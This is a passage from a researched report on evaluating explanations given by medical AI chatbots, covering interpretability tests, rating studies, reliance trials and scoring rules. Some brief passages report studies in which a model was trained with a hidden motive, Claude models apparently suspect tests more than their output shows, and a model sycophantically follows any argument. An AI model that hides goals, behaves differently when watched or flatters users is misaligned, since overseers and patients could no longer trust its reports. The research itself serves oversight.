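| Model | Probability of the right answer beforehand | Change with the right pattern | Advantage over random patterns |
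|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | +6.9 | +4.4 |
| II-Medical-8B | 11.1% | +7.8 | +6.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 49.6% | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 48.3% | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 55.3% | +0.1 | 0.0 |

The advantage can exceed the change because random patterns sometimes made a model worse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all eleven models use the concepts. The results for the Qwen models fit this conclusion well, but it is hard to accept for the last two models in the table, although MedGemma-4B's feature set came from its parent model and may have fitted it badly.

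A concept can also be easy to read in layers where changing it has little effect on the answer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, strengthening and weakening the concept's pattern moved the answer more than ten times as much in some layers as in others where the concept was about equally easy to read. The effective layers in the Qwen models were in the second half of the network. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, which switched off layers and swapped activations between runs, places most of the medical processing of Llama 3.3 70B in the first half. The models and tasks differ, but a tester evidently can't assume that the same location will work for every product.

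In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between reading a model's internal activity and changing its output. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a danger such as a drug interaction. The model's answers flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. The researchers describe this as a 53-point gap between the information in the model's activations and its answers.

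That figure overstates the gap. The two percentages measure different things, and the 45% came from a program that searched the answers for set phrases and missed many warnings. A better program raised it to 73%. The probe may also have had an easy task, since a doctor had written 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would rank a dangerous case above a harmless one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half.

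Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with danger and set the top 20 to the levels typical of dangers the model had caught, but no answer changed. They suspect that later layers compensated for the change. Their feature set may also have been poor, since about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active per token, compared with about 77 in a set of similar size in *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical answers that flip when someone rewords the question. The best of Basu and colleagues' other methods corrected 19 of the 79 missed dangers but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

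If a developer reports only that a "blood clot" feature was active when its model advised the woman with the sore calf, that is weak evidence that the feature affected the advice. The developer also has to show that suppressing the feature changes the advice.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical work that tested the causal role of internal representations or compared them with the reasoning a model states. Given these interventions, the claim about causal tests now looks too strong, but the claim about stated reasoning still seems right, since neither Basu's nor Vaidyanathan's team checked a model's explanations against its internal activity. The closest thing to such a check is still the handful of medical prompts in Anthropic's paper.

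### Translating activity into text

Graphs take trained people a long time to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. It uses two further copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

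In one test, an auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. The translations also suggested that Claude models suspect a test more often than their output shows. This matters when scoring explanations, because a model might explain itself differently in a test than to a patient.

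The translations are explanations too, and can be plausible without being faithful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. Some translations mention phrases that the text never contained. Anyone can catch these errors by rereading the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. A tester who read "her sister suspects a clot" in a translation should likewise remove the sister from the message and see whether the advice changes. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

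These tools have changed what Anthropic's researchers aim for. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that the team has moved from trying to explain models completely to work that could help safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

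Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons in modern models can be understood without a second network. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% have one main function when a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. He calls this a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, lend it some support. Neurons they selected from open models, with no further training, generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If this holds up, internal checks will take less work, but they will still require working out how the neurons combined to produce a particular piece of advice.

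### Who can look inside

These checks require access to the model's parameters, or at least its activations. Afolabi and colleagues had neither for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so they had to use black-box tests. A hospital that buys access to such a product is also limited to black-box tests.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could hire someone to check the model's explanations against its internal activity with existing tools. Anthropic has released its translation code, with trained versions for several open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have published a tool that needs less computing power and reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The results would apply only to the model checked, and the differences among the eleven models Vaidyanathan studied suggest that even closely related models need separate checks.

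For a closed product, the developer has to run the check or give an auditor access. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that examining the internals of a model used as a medical device is as necessary as examining its answers. A buyer without access could still choose the test cases. It could send the developer fifty patient messages, some with a relative's guess added. It could then ask which stated reasons had a measurable effect inside the model, what happened when the same intervention was applied to random patterns, and for how many messages the method gave no clear result. If the method did as well as Anthropic's graphs, it would give no clear result for about 37 of the fifty messages.

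## Measuring what explanations do for patients and professionals

A hospital that can't look inside a model can still study how people respond to its explanations. It can measure whether the woman with the sore calf likes the explanation, understands it, can predict from it what the model would have advised if she hadn't flown, and makes a better decision about seeing a doctor. Each outcome has to be measured separately because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

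### Ratings and how far raters agree

In a rating study, people read answers without knowing which model wrote them and score each one, usually from 1 to 5, on qualities such as clarity. The researchers average the scores and check how far the raters agree. If they hardly agree, a different panel might have ranked the models differently. A common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation:

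ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + (V(raters) + V(rest)) / k]

V(answers) is the variance from differences between the answers, V(raters) is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, V(rest) is the variance from all other disagreement, and k is the number of raters whose scores go into each average. A result of 1 means another panel would give the same averages, while a result of 0 means the averages reflect only who was on the panel.

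Afolabi and colleagues added a rating study to their experiments on exam questions. Their three models each answered 30 questions that patients had posted on a Reddit forum, and five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers. The table gives the average scores.

| Quality | Raters | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Physicians | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
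| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Appropriate urgency | Physicians | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Clear steps to take | Lay people | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Lay people | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Trustworthiness | Lay people | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

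The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT on everything except logical consistency. Afolabi and colleagues report that the lay people rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them. That is true of trust, even though the physicians saw a difference in accuracy. But the lay people also found ChatGPT's advice the easiest to act on and the hardest to understand.

ChatGPT's answers tended to be harder for the lay people to understand when the physicians rated them as more accurate (correlation −0.37) or more complete (−0.38). This is plausible, since a fuller answer has more to follow, but the evidence is thin. With 30 questions, the 95% interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.65 to −0.02. The researchers also calculated 45 such correlations, of which eight passed the usual threshold for significance, and chance alone would produce about two.

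The panels were also too small to give stable scores. The intraclass correlation for the panel's average score was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay people. By the formula, that implies about 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single lay person. To reach 0.8, the study would have needed about 21 physicians or 40 lay people. The lay people were on average about 25 years old, and all had a degree or were studying for one, so their ratings are a poor guide to what an older patient with less schooling would understand.

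The paper's abstract describes the physicians as assessing faithfulness, but none of their scales measured it. On Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, none could have.

Rating studies commonly omit faithfulness. In August 2026, Yang and Ko reviewed 71 of these studies in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*. They sorted what the studies rated into accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency, with no category for faithfulness. Forty-seven of the studies had panels of five or fewer members, and 22 of those had only one or two. Most studies used five-point scales or marking schemes that the researchers had devised themselves, so a "4 for clarity" in one study may not mean the same as in another.

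A high rating for an explanation may not even indicate that the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people rate how well an AI system justified its answers to factual questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51.

### Reading grades

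Researchers can estimate how hard a text is to read without asking anyone. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives the US school grade at which a pupil should be able to follow it:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives a grade level of 0.6 for "See a doctor today. You may have a blood clot in your leg." It gives 21.5, higher than any school grade, for "Unilateral swelling after prolonged immobility necessitates urgent evaluation for deep vein thrombosis."

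The reading-grade formula counts only the lengths of words and sentences. "You have risk factors for DVT" scores below grade 5, although many adults wouldn't know the abbreviation. "Rest your leg and wait a week" also scores well, but could be dangerous advice. A reading grade therefore needs to be accompanied by at least measures of jargon and accuracy.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RephQA*, used all three on 25 models, most of them now old. They collected 533 public health questions with expert-reviewed answers and calculated the share of medical terms in each reply. To measure accuracy, they turned each reference answer into a multiple-choice question and checked whether a language model could answer it from the reply.

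Their abstract reports that most models fail to meet readability standards, but this depends on whether grade 6 is an exact target or an upper limit. The researchers treated it as an exact target, so a reply at grade 3 also counted as a miss. Fifteen of the 25 models averaged below grade 6 on all four kinds of question, which a patient would presumably welcome. No model came near the researchers' other target, which was to use no medical terms.

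The main results also seem to come from models that Qiu and colleagues had told to write simply, because for the three models they also tested without that instruction, the main figures match the results with it. Without the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B wrote between grade 8 and grade 10, which is closer to what a patient who just types a question would get.

Simpler answers were sometimes less accurate. On requests for advice, when Qwen2.5-7B was instructed to write more simply, its reading level fell from grade 7.9 to 3.6 and its accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. BioMistral-7B, a model with medical training, went from grade 8.7 to 6.2, but its accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. A buyer who wants plain language would have to check the accuracy of the plain version, since results for the original may not apply to it.

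### Predicting the model's advice in a changed case

Ratings and reading grades don't show whether an explanation tells readers anything about the model. A prediction task does:

1. Show a reader the woman's message, the model's advice and its explanation.
2. Change one fact in the message, for instance by removing the flight, and ask the reader what the model would now advise.
3. Give the changed message to the model several times and record its usual advice.
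4. Repeat the task with other readers who see the advice but not the explanation.

The score compares the two groups of readers:

gain = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p₁ is the share of correct predictions with the explanation and p₀ the share without it. If 70% of predictions are correct without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.5, so the explanation removed half of the errors.

Like the removal test, this task changes the question, but it scores what the reader learned from the explanation. An explanation that gives the flight as a reason may lead the woman to expect different advice without the flight. If the model would have sent her to a doctor anyway, the explanation has made her prediction worse, so the gain can be negative.

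The tester should pick changes that alter the advice in about half the cases. If the model recommends same-day care for nine in ten of the changed messages, a reader who always predicts same-day care will be right 90% of the time and has little to gain from any explanation. Doctors can also do well without the explanation, because they can predict sound advice from their own knowledge of medicine. Comparing them with readers who see no explanation partly controls for this, provided that both groups have similar training.

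The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from this kind of task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used other models as the readers and found that a model's own explanations generally improved their predictions, and helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers. The model's own explanations must therefore contain some information about it that an outsider couldn't have supplied. This is compatible with the results on planted hints, because an explanation can be informative about most changes to a message and still omit one detail, such as the sister.

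It is unclear how far this applies to patients. A language model can read an explanation closely and apply it to thousands of changed cases, while a worried person may skim it once. Finding out whether the woman would do as well as the model requires running the task on people like her.

### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

A reader who can predict a model's advice may still not make better decisions. To test whether an explanation improves decisions, a study has to include both right and wrong advice. If all the advice were right, an explanation that produced blind trust would get a perfect score. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so researchers record how often readers do each.

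Kim and colleagues ran a study of this kind with the 308 people mentioned above. Each person answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. The researchers based the questions on surprising trivia from children's books and kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Theta's answer sometimes came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

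| What people saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation, people agreed with Theta's answer more often when it was wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions on which the wrong answer sounds more likely than the right one. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

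Whether that is good for users depends on how often the system is right. Suppose the same percentages held for a health chatbot that gives right advice on 900 of 1,000 questions. Without explanations, readers would follow about 605 pieces of right advice and 78 pieces of wrong advice. With explanations, they would follow 704 and 83, which is 99 more pieces of right advice and about 5 more of wrong advice. The explanations would do more good than harm unless following one piece of wrong advice was more than about 21 times as harmful as missing one piece of right advice. For a chatbot that was right only half the time, that threshold would be 2.4 times.

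In health, the harms from the two errors can easily be that unequal. A woman with a clot who follows bad advice to rest at home may die, while a runner who ignores good advice about a pulled muscle may just limp for longer. A trial should therefore report the rates of the two errors separately, so that a buyer can weight them to suit the patients in question.

The 4.6-point rise in agreement with wrong answers is also uncertain. Each percentage in the table comes from 308 decisions, so chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The rise in agreement with right answers is much more certain.

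Sources protected people from wrong answers better than explanations did. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. People clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time, and some wrote that just having links made an answer more credible. Kim and colleagues also found that the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Chatbots often cite pages that don't support their claims, and such links might help less or not at all.

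People also relied less on wrong answers with inconsistent explanations than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. The contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may have made the difference. If the effect is real, training a model to write more consistently without making it more accurate would remove a useful warning.

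Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta's answer was right, 71% of people had a follow-up question they would have liked to ask if it gave only the answer, against 28% if it added an explanation. The drop was nearly as large when the answer was wrong. A follow-up question may be a patient's best chance of discovering that the model's answer is based on the wrong kind of contraceptive pill.

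### Longer explanations and stated doubt

The length of an explanation can by itself affect people's confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o was right. The questions covered many subjects.

The researchers then took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and calculated how often people had been more confident in the right one. Guessing would give 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached about 60%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs, so the models held information about their likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

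In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. People were more confident after reading the long ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A".

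A model's statements about how sure it was helped people when they matched its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the model wrote that it was not sure when its internal confidence was low, and that it was sure when its internal confidence was high. In those cases, people estimated more accurately how likely the model's answers were to be correct and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

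Their decisions didn't improve, however. People who doubted an answer to a specialist question usually had no better one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right on 39% of those questions. The woman with the sore calf is better off because she can call a doctor instead of diagnosing herself if the model's answer is marked as uncertain. A study of expressed uncertainty in health advice should give participants the option of consulting a doctor.

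### Clinicians and a biased model

An early large test of explanations with professionals was discouraging, even though professionals have the knowledge to check explanations and might be expected to use them better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI help, they were right 73.0% of the time.

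A reasonably accurate AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also trained biased models. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference (the figures are rounded) was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out that explanations gave some useful protection.

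The explanations were heat maps that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For the age-biased model, they could highlight low bone density, which is common in old people and irrelevant to pneumonia. This was fairly faithful, since it showed what the model was using. A clinician who understood it should have become suspicious, but few seem to have done so. A faithful explanation protects patients only if its readers can recognize a bad reason.

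Heat maps have helped little in other tests. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. We can infer little from any of these results about explanations in words, which can state outright that the model is using the patient's age.

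### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) tested explanations in words and is the most favourable trial so far. In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice in different formats. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation accompanying the diagnosis was correct.

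| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

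Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists without AI. It did 7.2 points better than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians catch a model's mistakes. That seems right compared with a list of five diagnoses, which led radiologists to follow most of the wrong advice, perhaps because five named options make it harder to think of a sixth. But radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the full reasoning. The advantage of full reasoning over a single diagnosis seems to come from radiologists following right advice more often and receiving more of it, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its steps.

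The researchers tried to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the better advice, with mixed results. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage in a model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. They had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills left the lead of step-by-step reasons over the single diagnosis at 7.0 points, but the interval then included zero. With 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, a few unusually good ones could have affected the results.

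The radiologists diagnosed more cases correctly with the step-by-step version, which is encouraging for a hospital whatever the cause. The trial did not test whether the steps were faithful. The radiologists found the different formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the differences in the radiologists' accuracy.

### Deliberately faulty explanations

A trial can also test whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a way to do this. The explanations listed how much each patient characteristic had contributed to a suggested insulin dose, and for ten cases the researchers shuffled these contributions. Experts checked that the shuffled explanations didn't happen to make medical sense. Clinicians chose a dose on their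 own, again after seeing the AI's dose, and a third time after seeing the faulty explanation, without knowing it was faulty.

A tester could do the same with the calf-pain advice. One group of readers would get the model's real explanation, and another would get an equally fluent one that gave the wrong reasons, such as her age and a recent cold. If both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong, the readers would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than the reasons in it.

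## Combining the measurements into a score

A hospital that ran all these tests on a chatbot would have many results, and someone would soon ask for a single score. Suppose the hospital compares two hypothetical systems on three measurements, each from 0 to 1: plausibility, as rated by a panel; source support; and faithfulness, as tested with planted hints. The last four rows of the table combine these measurements in different ways.

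| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (P) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Source support (S) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Faithfulness (F) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Minimum of 0.50 on each part | Fails | Passes |

The average is the sum of the scores divided by 3. The other two means are:

geometric mean = (P × S × F)^(1/3)

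harmonic mean = 3 / (1/P + 1/S + 1/F)

System A's explanations are convincing and decently sourced, but they usually leave out a hint that changed the answer. A's average score is still as good as System B's. Rules for combining the measurements differ in how far they let a strength in one part make up for a weakness in another.

### Averaging

An average lets a point gained on one part make up for a point lost on another. This is reasonable only when the parts measure the same thing, as with the rates of acknowledging five kinds of hint that patients give about equally often.

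In *AI Explainability Scorecard*, Novack (2025) has a rater score each type of AI system from 1 to 5 on five criteria: faithfulness, comprehensibility, consistency, accessibility (how easily one can get an explanation) and optimization clarity (whether the explanation helps engineers improve the system). The overall score is the average. Large language models get 2 for faithfulness, 1 for consistency, 2 for optimization clarity, and 5 for both comprehensibility and accessibility, which gives an overall score of 3. Novack rates transformers separately and gives them 3 for faithfulness and 2.6 overall. Most language models are transformers, so the same kind of network scores higher overall but lower on faithfulness once it explains itself in readable English.

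An average won't necessarily expose an unsound explanation, although Novack claims in a later version, *Why “The AI Explained It” Isn't Good Enough*, that the score will do so however readable the explanation is. A system with the lowest mark for soundness and consistency and the highest for everything else would score 3.4, which is what the original scorecard gives ordinary neural networks.

The scorecard doesn't specify a test for faithfulness, so the reliability of that mark is limited by the rater's knowledge of the research. It also has no criterion for whether the medical content is correct or the sources support it. If a chatbot gave the woman with the sore calf a reason that was wrong for her kind of pill, its marks would stay the same.

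### Penalizing the weakest part

The geometric and harmonic means make a weak part count for more. System A's plausibility is 4.5 times its faithfulness, so a small gain in faithfulness raises its geometric mean 4.5 times as much as the same gain in plausibility would. For the harmonic mean, which is harsher on weak parts, the factor is 4.5², or about 20. Either mean suits a ranking for clinicians who use the reasons to check the advice, since they need every part to work.

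Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, use the harmonic mean to score medical explanations, though their formula looks different at first:

T = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)² / [2(P + F)]

The first term is the average of plausibility (P) and faithfulness (F), and the second is a penalty for any gap between them. The formula simplifies to their harmonic mean, 2PF/(P + F).

This rule treats plausibility and faithfulness the same, which is questionable. An explanation with plausibility of 0.9 and faithfulness of 0.2 scores 0.33. So does one with the figures reversed, as might happen if the chatbot gave the sister's guess as its reason and that was its real reason. As Jacovi and Goldberg suggest, the convincing but unfaithful explanation is the more dangerous of the two.

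Half of the plausibility score is correctness, which measures how similar the explanation is to one that an expert wrote. A program turns both texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists. This measure is crude, and it gave a garbled text that mentioned a "Kubernetes lesson" a score of 0.88 against an expert's explanation about rib fractures. Shailya and colleagues therefore multiply the similarity by a weight, which is the share of the explanation's medical terms that the expert also used, raised to the power 0.2. The garbled text had no medical terms, so its score dropped to 0. The weight is otherwise lenient, since an explanation keeps 72% of its similarity score when the expert used only one in five of its medical terms. As a further check, a larger model guesses the question from the explanation, and the guess is compared with the real question.

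The other half of the plausibility score is consistency, which is 1 minus the variance of the similarity scores. To measure it, the model explains its answer five times and also answers three rewordings of the question. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation was gibberish by the fifth run, and its similarity had fallen from 0.87 to 0.32. Even if the five runs were split between those two values, consistency would be about 0.93. All six models in the study scored at least 0.96, so this half of the score is nearly constant.

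Faithfulness has three components:

- For contextual faithfulness, the model names five keywords that matter to its answer, and the tester deletes them all. If the model doesn't then reply that it lacks information, it scores 0. If it does, the tester deletes the keywords one at a time and counts the share of "unknown" replies.
- For counterfactual stability, a larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer. The model under test gets full marks if it then switches to that answer.
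- For the question-answering score, a larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the model under test judges whether its explanation answers them.

Only the first of these resembles a removal test, and a model can do well on it by answering "unknown" too readily. Shailya and colleagues say that Meditron, a medical model, did this. The second rewards a model for following any argument it is given. If the explanation were rewritten to describe the woman's swelling as trivial, the chatbot would get full marks for advising rest. Ji and colleagues would penalise much the same behaviour as sycophancy. The third measures whether the model judges the explanation to be complete, which has little to do with what produced the answer.

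The table gives the results on QPain, a set of cases about pain treatment, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. The first three models were trained on medical data.

| Model | QPain: P | F | LExT | PubMedQA: P | F | LExT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Meditron | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| MMed-Llama3 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
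| Llama3 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Phi3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Plausibility hardly varies, so the ranking depends mostly on faithfulness. Gemma's total nearly doubles from one set to the other, mostly because its contextual faithfulness rises from 0 to 0.47. The reported faithfulness figures seem to leave out the question-answering score, since in 11 of the 12 cases they equal the average of the other two components. Including that score would lower Llama3's total on QPain from 0.66 to 0.57.

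To use LExT on the calf-pain advice, a hospital would need an expert's explanation for every test message and an answer that can be reversed, such as "see a doctor today" or "don't". The score would not detect that a linked page said nothing about contraception. It would probably also miss the sister, because the tester deletes only the keywords that the model selects.

### Floors and caps

A minimum on each part suits a buyer or regulator who has to say yes or no. System A fails however well it writes.

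*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of such hurdles for medical imaging. The researchers work at the FDA, but the paper isn't FDA policy. An explanation has to pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity (the paper's word for faithfulness), in that order, before doctors test its usefulness. This order saves money because only the last step needs a study with people. The results go on a card that also describes the method, its intended audience and its known failures. The paper sets no pass marks, so developers have to justify their own for each use.

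Lago and colleagues tried the first three steps on heat maps for 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. To measure consistency, they lowered the X-ray dose or rotated the image and measured how much the heat map changed. They measured plausibility as the overlap between the highlighted area and the true lesion. To measure fidelity, they disrupted the model or removed the highlighted region, then compared the heat maps and the model's accuracy before and after. They compared two heat-map methods, and the one that switches off parts of the model did better on both plausibility and fidelity.

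A rater could adapt most of this to written answers by rewording the woman's message, asking a doctor about the reasons and deleting the mention of the flight. Disrupting the model by scrambling its parameters would be no use, because a chatbot's advice and reasons would both turn to gibberish and any explanation would pass. The four criteria also don't cover cited sources.

The order of the steps causes a more serious problem. Lago and colleagues describe a heat map that highlights patient information in the background of the image, because a flawed model uses it to tell the sick from the healthy. The heat map is faithful but implausible. If an explanation must pass each step to reach the next, this one fails on plausibility and is never tested for fidelity, although it would reveal the flaw. The same would happen if a chatbot accurately reported relying on the sister. Elsewhere the paper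 recommends evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently, which is better advice for language models.

A cap sets a floor for one essential item by limiting the total score of any answer that misses it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* recommends caps for checklist marking, in a design that nobody has yet built. A rater would answer yes-or-no questions written for the particular case, with weights fixed in advance. For the calf-pain message, nine items, such as whether the answer mentions the swelling, might be worth one point each. The tenth might be whether it tells the woman to call an ambulance if she becomes breathless or her chest hurts. An answer that missed only the tenth item would score 0.90 without weights, or 9/14 (0.64) if that item counted five times. A cap could limit the score to 0.40, however good the rest of the answer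 was.

The review cites a test by Ismail and colleagues in which models satisfied 80% to 90% of the low-stakes items on clinicians' checklists but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. It also recommends scoring completeness and correctness separately, because an answer can cover every expected point and still get several wrong.

Such a checklist would catch a missing warning that LExT and the Scorecard could overlook. But a rater can't tell from the answer whether the AI based its advice on the swelling. The review considers six parts of clinical reasoning and finds that existing instruments cover faithfulness least well. It proposes measuring faithfulness in a companion experiment and keeping it out of the marks for completeness and correctness.

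### Publishing the parts

That proposal suggests that the developer should publish a profile, which lists each score separately. Readers can then combine A's three scores by whichever rule suits them, whereas they couldn't recover those scores from 0.63. A patient who only wants clear and correct advice might reasonably choose A, but a doctor who reads the reasons to find out what the model overlooked should choose B.

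The parts also lack a common unit. A panel's rating of 4.1 out of 5 becomes 0.82 if one divides by 5, but 0.78 if the lowest possible rating, 1, counts as zero. A faithfulness score of 0.20 from a removal test may be close to the best possible when the question contains redundant facts, so a floor of 0.50 could reject a faithful explanation. A possible remedy is to adjust the floor using Shen's comparison with a predictor whose explanations are known to be faithful. If that predictor scores only 0.40 on the same questions, a system that scores 0.20 has reached half of what was attainable.

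A total is still convenient for someone who has to reduce forty products to five. They could drop any product that falls below a floor, rank the rest by the geometric mean, and then read the profiles of the top five.

### Differences that could be chance

Suppose a system passes on 80 of 100 test questions. With a different 100 questions of the same kind, it might have passed on 74 or 85. The Wilson interval, which the reasoning benchmark *CogniLoad* (2025) uses for its error bars, gives a plausible range for the true rate:

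interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of questions passed, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 80 passes out of 100 questions, the interval is about 0.71 to 0.87.

Developers who report error bars usually use the simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated data with a known true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. The formula also gives an interval of zero width when a system passes every question or none. If none of six explanations acknowledged a hint, it would put the true rate at exactly zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.39. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

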